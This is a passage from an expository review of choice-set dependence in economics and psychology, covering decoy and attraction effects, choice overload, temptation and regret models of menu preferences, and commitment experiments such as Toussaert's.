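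They apply it to the diner who switches to steak when he learns that the kitchen also serves frog's legs. In his experience, salmon is the better choice 70% of the time in restaurants with short menus, and steak is the better choice 70% of the time in restaurants with longer ones. If he thinks there is a probability p that he is in the first kind of restaurant, the desirability of each dish is

salmon: 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)

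steak: 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p).

The diner orders the salmon when p is above one half. If the frog's legs lower p to 0.2, salmon scores 0.38 and steak 0.62, so he orders the steak. He only needs to know which dish turned out better on each kind of menu, not what either dish is worth to him.

Srivastava and Schrater prove that such an agent ends up with an ordinary ranking of the options under three conditions. The better of two options must be the same on every menu that has both, the results from different menus must fit together without cycles, and, over a long enough history, each of the two must appear without the other on equally many menus. The last condition ensures that the agent's history of menus contains no useful information. An agent whose history fails this condition can therefore make context-dependent choices even if the options have fixed values. A utility function u(x, A) of an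 option and its menu can represent the diner's switch by ranking salmon higher on the short menu and steak higher on the long one, so Srivastava and Schrater go too far when they claim that no such function could.

### An agent that compares because it calculates badly

The agents considered so far learn values on one menu and take them to another. Limited capacity can also produce a reversal within a single decision, with every option fully described. Chen, Chang and Howes, in *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making*, trained a reinforcement-learning agent to choose between three gambles, each with a probability of winning and a prize. Before choosing, the agent can gather information in two ways:

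- It can calculate a gamble's expected value by multiplying the probability by the prize, but the answer includes a random error.
- It can compare two gambles to see which has the higher probability or which has the larger prize. With some probability, it gets a random answer instead.

The agent gains 1 point for choosing the gamble with the highest expected value, loses 1 for choosing either of the others, and receives a small penalty for each calculation or comparison. Chen and colleagues also trained one agent that could only calculate and one that could only compare. Without noise, all three agents chose almost perfectly. At every nonzero noise level tested, the agent that could do both chose gambles with a higher average expected value than either of the others.

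That agent also responds to decoys. Suppose gambles A and B have the same expected value, but A has a better chance of winning and B has a larger prize. When there is a third gamble, D, that is worse than A in both respects, the agent chooses A more often than B, as people do, although its training did not specifically reward it for paying attention to D.

A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose the values of A, B and D are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent is so bad at arithmetic that it learns nothing by calculating. It can still tell that A is worth more than D, because A is better in both respects, but it can't rank A against B, because each is better in one. Being worth more than D is evidence that A is good, and the agent has no such evidence about B. If this is all it knows, it should expect A to be worth 2/3, B 1/2 and D 1/3, and the probability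 that A is the best of the three rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

If the agent could calculate perfectly, it would already know the values of A and B, and D would add no information. Comparing options therefore becomes more useful as the agent's calculations get worse. In a decoy experiment, the experimenter makes A and B equally good, so the agent gains nothing by preferring A. But the agent trained on randomly drawn gambles, where an option that clearly beats another is usually better than average.

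Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, explain why some comparisons are so much easier than others. In their model, the ease of comparing two options increases with the ratio of their overall difference in value to the sum of their differences on each feature. The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good in every respect, and it falls as advantages and disadvantages cancel out. Consider three of their phone plans, for someone who uses 20 gigabytes a month:

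| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte | Total cost | Ratio when compared with plan Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $11.00 | $3.45 | $80.00 | 0.995 |
| Y | $32.00 | $1.60 | $64.00 | 0.46 |
| Z | $10.95 | $4.45 | $99.95 | |

Plan Y saves more than plan X does, but it is harder to see that Y beats Z, because the higher fee offsets much of the saving on data. In experiments on similar choices between two options, Shubatt and Yang found that people's choices were more than four times as likely to be wrong or inconsistent when the ratio was lowest as when it was highest. With only two options, the model produces errors but no systematic bias. A bias appears when a third option is easy to compare with one of the first two and hard to compare with the other.

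Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The decoy influenced their agent more when calculation was noisier, and less when comparison was noisier or gathering information carried a larger penalty. The agent also adapted to the menu. It usually calculated the three expected values first. On most randomly drawn menus it then chose immediately, but on the decoy menus it usually compared prizes before choosing. *Implications of Human Irrationality for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chang and Howes, 2020), an earlier version of the study, concludes that designers should give some reinforcement-learning agents the ability to compare options.

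Under Chen and colleagues' training reward, the agent loses the same point whether it narrowly misses the best gamble or picks a terrible one, so its reward for a gamble depends on what else was on the menu. A designer might not want to copy this feature. The value of the comparisons doesn't depend on it, since the agent also did better with them when Chen and colleagues measured the expected value of its choices, and an earlier analysis by Howes and others had found the same reversals in an agent that maximised expected value.

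### What separates this from a built-in correction

Samuelson and Swinkels's agent, like Chen and colleagues' agent, responds to the menu because it processes information poorly, and neither would do so if its processing had been perfect from the start. But natural selection fixes the penalty that Samuelson and Swinkels's agent incurs for refusing a visible steak, so the penalty remains even if the agent later becomes an expert on nutrition. Chen and colleagues' agent has no such penalty. It learned to use decoys because its calculations were unreliable, and an agent with the same reward but reliable calculations would learn to do without them. Because the agent learns this response itself, nobody has to know in advance which mistakes it will make.

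The two views also differ on what the agent wants. Samuelson and Swinkels's agent dislikes leaving the steak, so it has a reason to avoid the table. An agent that uses the menu only to estimate values gets useful evidence from a decoy, so it would have no reason to pay to have the decoy removed.

A better processor should therefore show less of the effect only if it is better at valuing each option separately. Making Chen and colleagues' agent better at comparing options strengthens the effect. Better processing can also strengthen rescaling, because an agent has to know the range of rewards in a context before it can rescale to it. Bavard and colleagues found that rescaling grew stronger as learning went on, and that it was stronger in the experiment where participants sometimes saw the reward the rejected symbol would have given. It was also stronger in people who could say afterwards that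 the symbols came in fixed pairs and how many pairs there were.

Bavard and colleagues conclude that rescaling is an active process that uses an explicit representation of the context. They also cite evidence that people rescale less under a heavy memory load. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people rescale simply because they lack capacity, since a memory load reduces their capacity further.

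## How far people's choices shift when a rejected option is added

Views of choice-set dependence differ on when a rejected option should matter, so the size of its effect and when it appears can help decide between them. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers add a decoy to a pair of products. The decoy can shift choices by more than 20 percentage points when people read about the products as columns of numbers, but the effect often disappears when people see or taste the products.

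### Attraction, compromise and similarity

In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked students to choose between six-packs of beer. Beer A cost $1.80 and was rated 50 out of 100 for quality, while beer B cost $2.60 and was rated 70. Adding a third beer can shift choices from B to A in three ways.

- **Attraction effect:** the third beer is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. It might cost $1.80 and have a rating of 40. Hardly anyone buys it, but more people buy A.
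- **Compromise effect:** the third beer is more extreme than A, with a price of $1.00 and a rating of 30. A is now the middle option and gains on B.
- **Similarity effect:** the third beer is almost the same as B, with a price of $2.65 and a rating of 71. It takes most of its buyers from B, so A gains on B.

The shares in this table are invented to show how the effects differ.

| Third beer | A | B | Third beer's share |
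|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | |
| $1.80, quality 40 (attraction) | 56% | 42% | 2% |
| $1.00, quality 30 (compromise) | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| $2.65, quality 71 (similarity) | 46% | 28% | 26% |

All three effects violate IIA, because adding the third beer raises the odds of A over B from even to better than even. Of the effects in this table, only the attraction effect also violates regularity, the weaker rule that adding an option can't raise the share of an existing one. If IIA holds, adding an option multiplies the shares of all existing options by the same factor, and since shares can't add up to more than 100%, none of those shares can rise. Any violation of regularity therefore violates IIA, but *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* notes that a violation of IIA need not violate regularity.

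The similarity effect is the same pattern as in the red bus example, and buyers with fixed tastes can produce it. A compromise effect violates regularity only if A takes more buyers from B than it loses to the third beer, which is hard when the third beer is popular. In the gambling experiment in *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, participants chose the third option in 27% of the compromise trials but only 2% of the attraction trials.

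### The experiment with the beers

In 1977, Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted. Huber and colleagues tried to contradict it by having 153 business students choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, each described by two attributes. Different groups saw decoys in different positions.

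On average, a decoy raised the share of the product it was meant to help by 9.2 percentage points. The share rose in 18 of the 24 cases they compared. The gain depended on where the decoy was:

| Decoy's position | Example, to help beer A | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same price, somewhat lower quality | $1.80, quality 40 | 13 points |
| Same price, much lower quality | $1.80, quality 30 | 13 points |
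| Higher price, lower quality | $2.20, quality 40 | 8 points |
| Higher price, same quality | $2.20, quality 50 | 4 points |

Range normalization can't be the whole explanation. A decoy with a rating of 30 stretches the range of qualities more than one with a rating of 40, so it should have helped A more, but it didn't. People may also compare the options in pairs and count the wins. A easily beats the decoy, while neither B nor the decoy clearly beats the other, so A has more wins.

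The effect was much weaker in individuals. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The favoured product's share was 53% without a decoy and 56% with one. Excluding the few cases where a student chose a decoy, four out of five choices were the same both times. Of the 109 choices that differed, 69 changed in the direction of the decoy's influence and 40 in the opposite direction, so many students were probably just changing their minds. Huber and colleagues suggest that some students remembered their earlier choices and repeated them, which would hide part of the effect.

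### Pictures, drinks and real goods

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, noticed that almost all demonstrations of the attraction effect described every attribute with a number. Shoppers rarely choose that way; someone buying a television, for example, judges picture quality by looking at the screen rather than by reading a numerical rating.

In 19 experiments, each with between 68 and 681 people, participants could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number. None showed an attraction effect. In one, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tasted a half-strength grape Kool-Aid. The share choosing normal grape was 53% without the weak drink and 39% with it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

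Other experiments kept the options the same and changed only how people learned about them. In one, participants chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of $507, which is worse than the second gamble in both probability and payoff. Some participants read the probabilities as numbers, and others saw them as the shaded part of a wheel. The table gives the share of participants who chose the option that the decoy was expected to make more popular.

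| Options | Participants | Numbers: without → with decoy | Pictures: without → with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | 507 | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| Gambles with smaller prizes | 791 | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| Televisions | 240 | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

Across the whole project, Frederick and colleagues found the effect in four of five experiments that used only numbers, two of five that added a picture or a verbal description, and none of the 27 that left at least one attribute without a number.

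Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce some well-known results. In an earlier classroom experiment with subscription offers like those in Colantonio and colleagues' study, 72% of 29 MBA students chose the joint subscription when print alone was offered at the same price, compared with 43% of 30 students who didn't see the print-only offer. They repeated this experiment with 256 people at a picnic and got 23% with the print-only offer and 26% without it. This should lower confidence in Colantonio and colleagues' result, which came from groups as small as those in the classroom.

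Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the effect, using 23 kinds of product, and got a reliable result only 11 times. Chance alone would produce at most about five such results at the usual 5% threshold, so the effect may not be zero. But 11 was significantly fewer than they should have found with samples of that size. As in the other project, pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect smaller.

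The original authors replied the same year. In a passage quoted by Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016), they argue that a decoy will have little influence on someone who already clearly prefers one of the other two options. This is a reasonable objection to the Kool-Aid experiment. If half of a group chooses grape, that half may love grape and the rest may love cherry, so a weak grape drink wouldn't change anyone's mind. The argument explains the gambles less well, because few people have a settled preference between those two gambles and it isn't obvious why a shaded wheel would give them one.

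Rath and Marupudi (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect* that the difference between numbers and pictures is superficial. In line with Shubatt and Yang's model, they think a decoy works when it is much easier to compare with one option than with the other. They showed people three discs, each with a price printed on it, and asked which had the lowest price per unit of area. Participants had to judge the areas by eye, but they still chose the disc favoured by the decoy over its rival 59% of the time on average, where 50% would mean no effect. The sample was only 30 people, but the result shows that a picture doesn't always remove the effect.

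To get the 59%, Rath and Marupudi computed the favoured disc's share separately for the decoys meant to favour each disc, then averaged the two shares. They took this method from *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022). Pooling the raw choices can show an effect where there is none. Suppose people choose X over Y by 60 to 30 when the decoy is meant to favour X, and by 40 to 20 when it is meant to favour Y, because more people choose the second decoy itself. People choose X twice as often as Y in both cases, so the decoy has no effect. But the pooled data contain 80 choices of the favoured option and 70 of its rival.

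A decoy can also hurt the option it resembles, as the weak grape drink may have done. This is called the repulsion effect. According to *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice*, it is more likely when attributes aren't numerical, and it may depend on how the options are arranged on the screen. Frederick and colleagues compare it to bad French food putting people off good French food. If so, the decoy may be changing what people believe about the similar option, as a suspicious offer can change what they think of the seller.

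### Shifts in odds and shifts in shares

*A map of decoy influence in multialternative economic choice* reports the most detailed experiment. Participants first guessed the monthly rent of 250 houses from photographs. They then saw three houses at a time, each with an asking rent, and ranked them by value for money. One house was modest and cheap. Another was better and more expensive, and the gap between the two asking rents was about the same as the gap between the participant's own guesses. The third ranged from a terrible deal to an excellent one. The analysis covered 189 people, who each made up to 1,060 choices and earned a bonus for accuracy.

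People showed clear attraction and compromise effects, but no similarity effect on average. The decoys shifted the choice between the first two houses by about 3 to 5 percentage points. A third house that was better than one of the two in both respects had the opposite effect, pushing people towards the other. People with a large attraction effect usually had a large compromise effect too (correlation 0.72) and a weaker similarity effect. One model reproduced the whole pattern by assuming that people exaggerate how far each attribute is from its average on the menu.

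The participants' task was to find the best value by their own estimates, so a bad third house gave them no reason to change how they ranked the other two. The shift is therefore a small mistake.

Experiments that always offer three options don't show what people would choose from the original pair, but they can still test regularity. Let p be the share that would choose A from {A, B}. If regularity holds, A's share with a decoy that favours A is at most p, and B's share with a decoy that favours B is at most 1 − p, so the two shares can't add up to more than 100%. When decoys shift the choice between A and B by 4 points, the sum exceeds 100% only if people choose the decoys less than about 4% of the time. A dominated decoy could meet that condition. A compromise option that attracts 27% of choices would have to shift the choice between the other two by about 37 points for the sum to exceed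 100%.

This may explain a result from the meta-analysis in *Where are the context effects?*, which combines 29,538 observations from 23 papers. All three effects reliably changed how often people chose one of the original options relative to the other, but the attraction and compromise effects had only a weak influence on absolute shares. An earlier meta-analysis, Heath and Chatterjee's *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands* (1995), found violations of IIA throughout, but violations of regularity only when the decoy favoured the higher-quality brand. The evidence that rejected options change the relative shares of the original options is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they increase any option's absolute share.

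Similar shifts occur when the choice affects other people. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, turned a set of gambles from a 1991 experiment into rescue plans after a natural disaster, with the same probabilities and amounts. The results closely matched those for the gambles. The effect also appeared, to varying degrees, in further experiments with several other moral dilemmas, some with attributes that weren't numbers. It varied partly because people disagreed about which attributes were better. An option that one participant sees as clearly worse than an alternative may not look worse to someone with different values, so it can't act as a decoy for both people. The same problem could have weakened some of the experiments with pictures and flavours.

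### Restaurants near better restaurants

Otto, Devine and colleagues (2022), in *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior*, looked for effects of the menu in 53,118 restaurant choices inferred from ratings on the review site Yelp. They treated all restaurants of one type in one neighbourhood, such as the pizzerias in part of Pittsburgh, as a menu. People were less likely to choose the top-rated restaurant when the menu's average rating was higher. The same was true of 1.6 million orders on the delivery service Deliveroo, but the effect was tiny. The odds of ordering from the top-rated restaurant fell by less than 2% for each unit that the average rating rose in their analysis.

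A more direct test of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) used only choices of the two highest-rated restaurants on each menu. When the remaining restaurants were better, people favoured the best over the second best less strongly. This violates IIA but, as in the red bus example, is consistent with fixed tastes. A good third restaurant could take most of its customers from the best one if, for instance, both are pizzerias. The data also don't show which restaurants each person considered.

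Yelp ratings also offer some evidence that better alternatives can increase satisfaction, unlike the steak that spoils the salad. People rated a restaurant higher, compared with its previous average, when the others nearby were better. Otto and colleagues suggest that good competitors lower people's expectations of a restaurant, so the meal is a pleasant surprise. In a follow-up experiment, 62 participants did expect to be less satisfied with a given restaurant when the other restaurants on offer had higher ratings.

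A simpler explanation for the high ratings is that someone who goes to a mediocre pizzeria when excellent ones are nearby probably has her own reasons for liking it. The follow-up measured only expectations, and Otto and colleagues leave open whether the menu changes how much people enjoy the food.

### Too many jams

The decoy experiments record only which option people choose, so they can't detect whether a menu raises or lowers the value of every option equally. Researchers can look for this effect in shops, because customers can also buy nothing, which becomes relatively more attractive when all the products lose value.

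In *When Choice is Demotivating*, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in a grocery store with either 24 jams or 6. The larger display drew more shoppers, but 3% of those who stopped at it bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. In a separate experiment, people who chose a chocolate from 30 were less satisfied with it than people who chose from 6.

Later results vary widely. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, a 2010 meta-analysis of 50 experiments by Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, found that the average effect of a larger assortment was close to zero. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman found that choice overload was more likely when the options were hard to compare or people didn't know what they wanted. Decoys seem to work better under much the same conditions. This pattern also suggests that the effort of choosing causes much of the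 problem. If so, a shopper who already knew her favourite jam would not be put off by the other 23.

### What should make the effects vanish

If choice-set dependence is simply a fault, practice and money at stake should reduce it. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* offers some support for this from UK wine purchases. Buyers favoured wines that were both better and cheaper than others on the menu, and the preference was stronger the more wines a bottle beat on both counts. Frequent buyers showed far less of this bias. A wine that beats many others is also likely to be a good buy, so the result depends on how well the analysis separates the effect of the other wines from the wine's own value. The bonuses in the house experiment didn't eliminate the effect of decoys.

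The result for frequent wine buyers also fits the view that the menu affects choices because it carries information, since these buyers already know more about wine. The house experiment fits that view less well, because participants had already valued every house themselves and a bad deal on one house told them little about the value of another.

If limited capacity is responsible, the attraction effect should depend on which comparisons are difficult. Rath and Marupudi tested this in a second experiment by asking people to compare fractions, which can take some thought (13/23 is larger than 31/71, for example). They varied how hard it was to compare the decoy with the rival option, and kept the comparison between the two main options about equally hard in both conditions. The attraction effect appeared only when the decoy was hard to compare with the rival. Every attribute was a number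 in both conditions, so the format alone can't explain the difference. A fraction has the same value whatever else is on the screen, so this is good evidence that decoys can change choices without changing what the options are worth.

Samuelson and Swinkels's penalty for refusing a salient option can't explain the attraction effect. If someone is choosing between salad and soup, a visible steak would lower the value of both equally, so it wouldn't shift the choice between them. The effect's absence with real drinks isn't evidence against their model, because half-strength Kool-Aid isn't tempting. A better test is whether people will give something up to keep a tempting option off the menu.

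## What the internal conflict costs: temptation, regret and paying for fewer options

A diner might pay to keep steak off the menu even though she would have ordered salad anyway. She may still be better off, because she no longer has to resist a craving. A designer who cares only about what she eats would see no benefit from the payment.

### What a refused steak costs the diner

Gul and Pesendorfer's model puts a price on the craving. In their notation, where u is an option's value on its own and v is its temptation, a menu A is worth

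max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)], minus max over y in A of v(y).

Suppose salad has u = 10 and v = 0, and steak has u = 6 and v = 3.

| Menu | What she eats | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 10 + 0 − 0 | 10 |
| Salad and steak | Salad | 10 + 0 − 3 | 7 |
| Steak only | Steak | 6 + 3 − 3 | 6 |

The steak she refuses lowers the menu's value to her by 3, so she would pay up to 3 to have it removed. If the steak were more tempting, with v = 5, she would eat it, because 6 + 5 is more than 10. The longer menu would then be worth 6, the same as steak alone. The steak can never lower the menu's value by more than 4, the difference between the two dishes on their own, because she eats it once resisting would lower the value by more than that.

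The three values follow a pattern that Gul and Pesendorfer call set betweenness. If a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then they rank the combined menu no higher than A and no lower than B. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person's ranking of menus fits their formula exactly when it satisfies set betweenness and three other standard axioms. Set betweenness follows from assuming that a rejected option can't make anyone happier and that only the most tempting option on the menu does harm.

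In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) object that set betweenness is too restrictive. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves mention unpredictable cravings as an exception. Suppose the diner craves meat on half the days and sweets on the other half, and that cake tempts her on sweet days as much as steak does on meat days. A menu of salad and steak is then worth 7 on the days she craves meat and 10 on the others, for an average of 8.5. A menu of salad and cake has the same average. A menu with all three dishes is worth 7 every day, which is worse than either.

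In *Uphill self-control*, Noor and Takeoka (2010) keep set betweenness but let each further bit of resistance be harder than the last. To do this, they give up the independence axiom, under which mixing two menus with the same third menu doesn't change which of the two is better.

### How regret differs from temptation

People may also want fewer options because they expect to wonder whether they chose badly. In the version of regret theory that Loomes and Sugden published in 1982, x(s) is the utility a person would get from x in state s if she hadn't had to choose it. If she takes x and gives up y, the result is worth

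x(s) + R(x(s) − y(s)),

where R is negative if y would have been better and positive if it would have been worse. She picks the option for which this is higher on average.

Suppose x is better than y by 1 on 80% of occasions and worse by 3 on the other 20%. A classical agent picks x, which is better by 0.2 on average. Now suppose R is zero for a gap of 1, but adds or subtracts 1 for a gap of 3. On the bad occasions, x is now worse by 5, because taking x subtracts 1 for regret and taking y would have added 1 for relief. The average becomes 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so an agent who takes regret and relief into account picks y.

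*Anticipating Regret* (Sarver, 2008) shows that regret can make a shorter menu better even when it never changes what a person chooses from a menu. In the model, regret is K times the gap between the best utility available in the state that occurs and the utility of what the person chose. In Sarver's example, a diner doesn't know which dish she will enjoy more. In one state, beef is worth 4 and chicken 1. In the other, beef is worth 2 and chicken 4. The two states are equally likely, so a menu with only beef is worth 3 on average and a menu with only chicken is worth 2.5. If the restaurant serves both, she orders beef, and half the time her regret is 2K, so the menu is worth 3 − K.

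| Menu | No regret (K = 0) | Mild regret (K = 0.25) | Strong regret (K = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef only | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Beef and chicken | 3 | 2.75 | 2 |
| Chicken only | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Sarver rearranges the formula to explain why the diner orders beef whatever K is. The value of a menu is (1 + K) times the expected utility of her choice, minus K times the expected utility of whichever option turns out best. The second amount is the same whatever she orders, so it is a level part, and only her choice of restaurant can reveal it.

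Both theories imply that a person may prefer a menu with only beef to one that also offers chicken. Once K is above 0.5, the regretful diner would even rather have only chicken, the dish she likes less, than a choice between the two. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner never would, because at worst she gives in to temptation and eats the chicken, which leaves her no worse off than if it had been the only dish.

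The temptation and regret models also treat compromises differently. Add fish, with u = 9 and v = 2, to the menu of salad and steak. The tempted diner orders the fish, and the menu is now worth 9 + 2 − 3 = 8 instead of 7. She would choose salad over fish if she had to commit to one, but when steak is also on the menu, the fish partly satisfies her craving. This cannot happen under Sarver's main axiom, dominance, because adding an option never improves a menu that already contains one the person would like at least as much as a commitment.

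Better information should also help the regretful diner more than the tempted one. If the regretful diner learns which dish she will enjoy, she orders it and has nothing to regret. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner already knows what each dish is worth to her and still has to resist the steak. In Sarver's theory, preferences between menus can't fully distinguish someone who is fairly sure of her tastes but prone to regret from someone who is less sure and regrets less.

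Regret may also contribute to the choice overload found in some experiments on large assortments. *Regret theory and the tyranny of choice* (Irons and Hepburn, 2007) adds Loomes and Sugden's theory to three models of search and finds that, beyond some number of options, each additional option lowers utility. In *Choice overload and asymmetric regret* (Buturak and Evren, 2017), people anticipate regret only about options other than the default, so they stick with the default more often as the menu grows. The same anticipated regret could lead a shopper who sees 24 jams to stick with the default of buying none.

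### An agent that stays away from the table

Samuelson and Swinkels penalize an agent for refusing a visible option, which gives it a similar reason to want a shorter menu. In their fourth example, the agent gets 1/8 for accepting the option and −1/4 for refusing it when it is salient. They imagine an agent that first chooses whether to eat at home, where there are diet dinners in the refrigerator and a steak in the freezer, or at a steakhouse with a supplementary menu for dieters.

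Suppose the agent will refuse steak whether it stays at home or goes to the steakhouse, but refusing at the steakhouse makes it worse off by 0.25. Since success is worth 1, it would accept a perceived chance of success up to 25 percentage points lower to stay at home. If it puts that chance at 60% after a diet meal at the steakhouse and 40% after one at home, it stays at home, because 40% is more than 60% − 25% = 35%. If those estimates are right, staying at home lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points and doesn't benefit the designer, because the agent would have refused the steak anyway.

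Avoiding the table can harm the designer even if the agent loses nothing by it. Suppose the agent rates refusing the steak 0.25 higher for its survival than eating it. At the table, the penalty for refusing cancels that advantage, and the agent eats because it likes steak. The designer wants this, because in such cases eating leads to success about 56% of the time and refusing only 50%. But the agent stays at home because it expects to be even better off with no steak to refuse.

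Suppose the agent knows in advance what it will think about the steak, can skip the table without a deduction from its reward, and has the same chance of success from a diet meal in both places. It will then go to the table only if the estimated chance of success from eating, plus 1/8, is higher than the estimated chance from refusing, which is the rule it would follow at the table if there were no penalty there. In the model, its success rate on these occasions falls from 56.6% to 55.5%, below the 56.4% it would achieve with the best single taste for steak and no penalty. The penalty therefore helps the designer only if the agent often can't avoid the table or doesn't foresee how it will feel there.

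### Ulysses, the ropes and the wax

The usual explanation for commitment is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose a person counts everything in the future at half its value. Eating a steak tonight gives her 6 units of pleasure but does her 8 units of harm tomorrow. In the morning both are in the future, so the steak is worth 3 − 4 = −1 and she plans to refuse it. At dinner it is worth 6 − 4 = 2 and she eats it. So in the morning she would pay a little to have the steak removed.

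She would pay nothing to have the steak taken off the menu if she knew she would refuse it. If eating the steak did her 14 units of harm tomorrow, it would be worth −1 to her at dinner, so she would refuse it. Seeing it on the menu wouldn't bother her, though it would bother Gul and Pesendorfer's diner.

Samuelson and Swinkels apply the distinction to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without going to them. If he was present-biased, the ropes made sense even if they made him miserable, because they kept him from going. An agent with choice-set-dependent utility benefits from losing an option only if the loss makes the option less salient. The ropes didn't stop the singing, so they would help such an agent only if knowing that he couldn't reach the Sirens made staying away less painful. Wax in his ears, like his sailors had, would have helped him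 more because it would have blocked out the singing.

The two explanations also differ on whether removing an option makes a person better off. The standard model of present bias treats a person as a series of selves who want different things. Removing the steak helps the diner's morning self but frustrates her dinner self, so it is not a clear improvement. In the temptation model, she has the same preferences all day and is better off without the steak. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, argue that in finite settings their model can produce all the behaviour that the present-bias approach explains and also allows for self-control.

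### Who pays to remove a temptation

To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs to know which menu people want, what they expect to choose from the longer one, and what they actually choose from it. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, collected all three from 120 people at New York University. Each participant wrote down a strange event from their life. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened it in front of everyone, looking surprised.

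Participants then had to watch a number that changed every second for about 45 minutes. Five times, without warning, they had to enter the latest number, and they earned $2 for each correct answer. Anyone who read the story during the task gave up payment for one of the five answers. Before starting, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, a free choice, and certain access. They also said how much money they would pay, or how much extra time they would spend on the task, to get a higher-ranked menu. Half the time, participants got the free choice regardless of their ranking, so Toussaert could observe people facing a temptation they had asked to avoid.

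| Ranking of the menus | Interpretation | Share by ranking alone | Share after offers to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access, free choice, certain access | Temptation that the person resists at a cost | 35.8% | 23.3% |
| No access, then the other two equally | Temptation that the person gives in to | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| No access, certain access, free choice | Guilt | 6.7% | 8.3% |

If people had ranked the menus at random, about 7.7% would have given each of these rankings. Only the first ranking was clearly more common than that. None of the 28 people in its last column expected to read the story if they had the choice. Classified by their rankings alone, 27 people with this pattern ended up with a free choice. Only one of them read the story, compared with a quarter of the other participants who had the choice.

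Nearly a quarter of the participants would pay to remove a temptation they expected to resist. The 43 people who originally gave the first ranking offered an average of only 14 cents to have no access instead of a free choice, and 18 of them offered nothing. Very few participants fitted the simple form of present bias, in which a person commits only because she expects to give in. Someone unsure whether she would give in could also produce the first ranking, but these participants were confident that they would resist.

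Mild regret is harder to rule out because, in Sarver's example with K = 0.25, the diner ranks the longer menu between the two shorter ones and expects to choose the dish she prefers on average, as Toussaert's participants did. Strong regret would have produced the ranking in the last row, which Toussaert attributes to guilt. That ranking was no more common than expected by chance.

Toussaert also tested whether having access to the story lowered performance on the task. Among people who were free to read it, 32% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 52% of those with no access. But people who wanted no access were more likely to be in the no-access group, and they also tended to do better. After Toussaert adjusted for this, the gap was about 19 percentage points and only marginally significant. It was larger among people for whom reading the story conflicted with their plans,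 which fits the idea that resisting the story took some of their attention.

*Information and Temptation* (2023) reports an experiment in which almost half the participants ranked menus in a way that implied they were tempted by information they would rather not have. Few of these participants made inconsistent choices over time, and for the rest the cost of self-control was large enough to matter economically. Committing to avoid the information was worth less to people who couldn't avoid learning part of it.

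Other evidence is weaker. Toussaert cites an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues in which 59% of participants wanted commitment when it was free, but almost nobody did when it cost 25 cents. *Temptation and Self Control*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, says there is arguably not much demand for commitment outside the laboratory. Behavioural economists set up most of the formal commitment schemes, which remain fairly small. But low demand is weak evidence against costly self-control, since someone who can resist temptation with little effort has little reason to sign a contract.

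People may also want a shorter menu for reasons other than temptation. In a laboratory experiment, Salgado (2006), in *Choosing to Have Less Choice*, found strong support for two. People can infer from a short menu which options are worth considering, and choosing from a long one takes more effort. Neither effect disappeared with practice. These effects are less likely to explain Toussaert's results, because her longer menu had only two options and participants knew both.

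If resisting temptation is unpleasant, records of what people do will understate the harm from temptation. Toussaert's example is a ban on smoking in public places. On the present-bias account, the ban helps smokers who are trying to quit. If resisting is also unpleasant, the ban helps former smokers too, including those who would never have started again. A tax on cigarettes might do little for former smokers, because they already don't buy any.

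### Which valuation speaks for the agent

The amount someone pays to avoid a temptation depends on how bad she expects it to be. If the craving turns out to be milder than she expected, she has paid too much. Robson and Samuelson discuss evidence that people also mispredict how other choices will make them feel. For example, people who think about moving to California expect to be much happier there, but Californians are no happier than anyone else.

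They explain how natural selection could produce this gap. Pleasure, like a neuron's firing rate, has a limited range and is imprecise, so natural selection favors utility that rises steeply over the outcomes the agent is likely to face. An agent that does well early in life will face better outcomes later, so its utility should adjust to them. But if it knew that success would raise the standard it had to meet, it would have less reason to succeed, so it chooses better when it doesn't foresee the adjustment.

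Robson and Samuelson ask whether economists should keep measuring well-being by decision utility, which guides choices, or whether people should learn to predict what they will experience and act on that. They leave the question open because they aim to explain why decision utility and experience differ. The same question applies to the steak. If the diner expects a craving to cost 3 and pays 2 to avoid it, but it would have cost only 1, the payment makes sense by her decision utility but leaves her worse off by 1 in experience. Toussaert's payments measure the expected cost, and only the results of the attention task give evidence about the actual cost.

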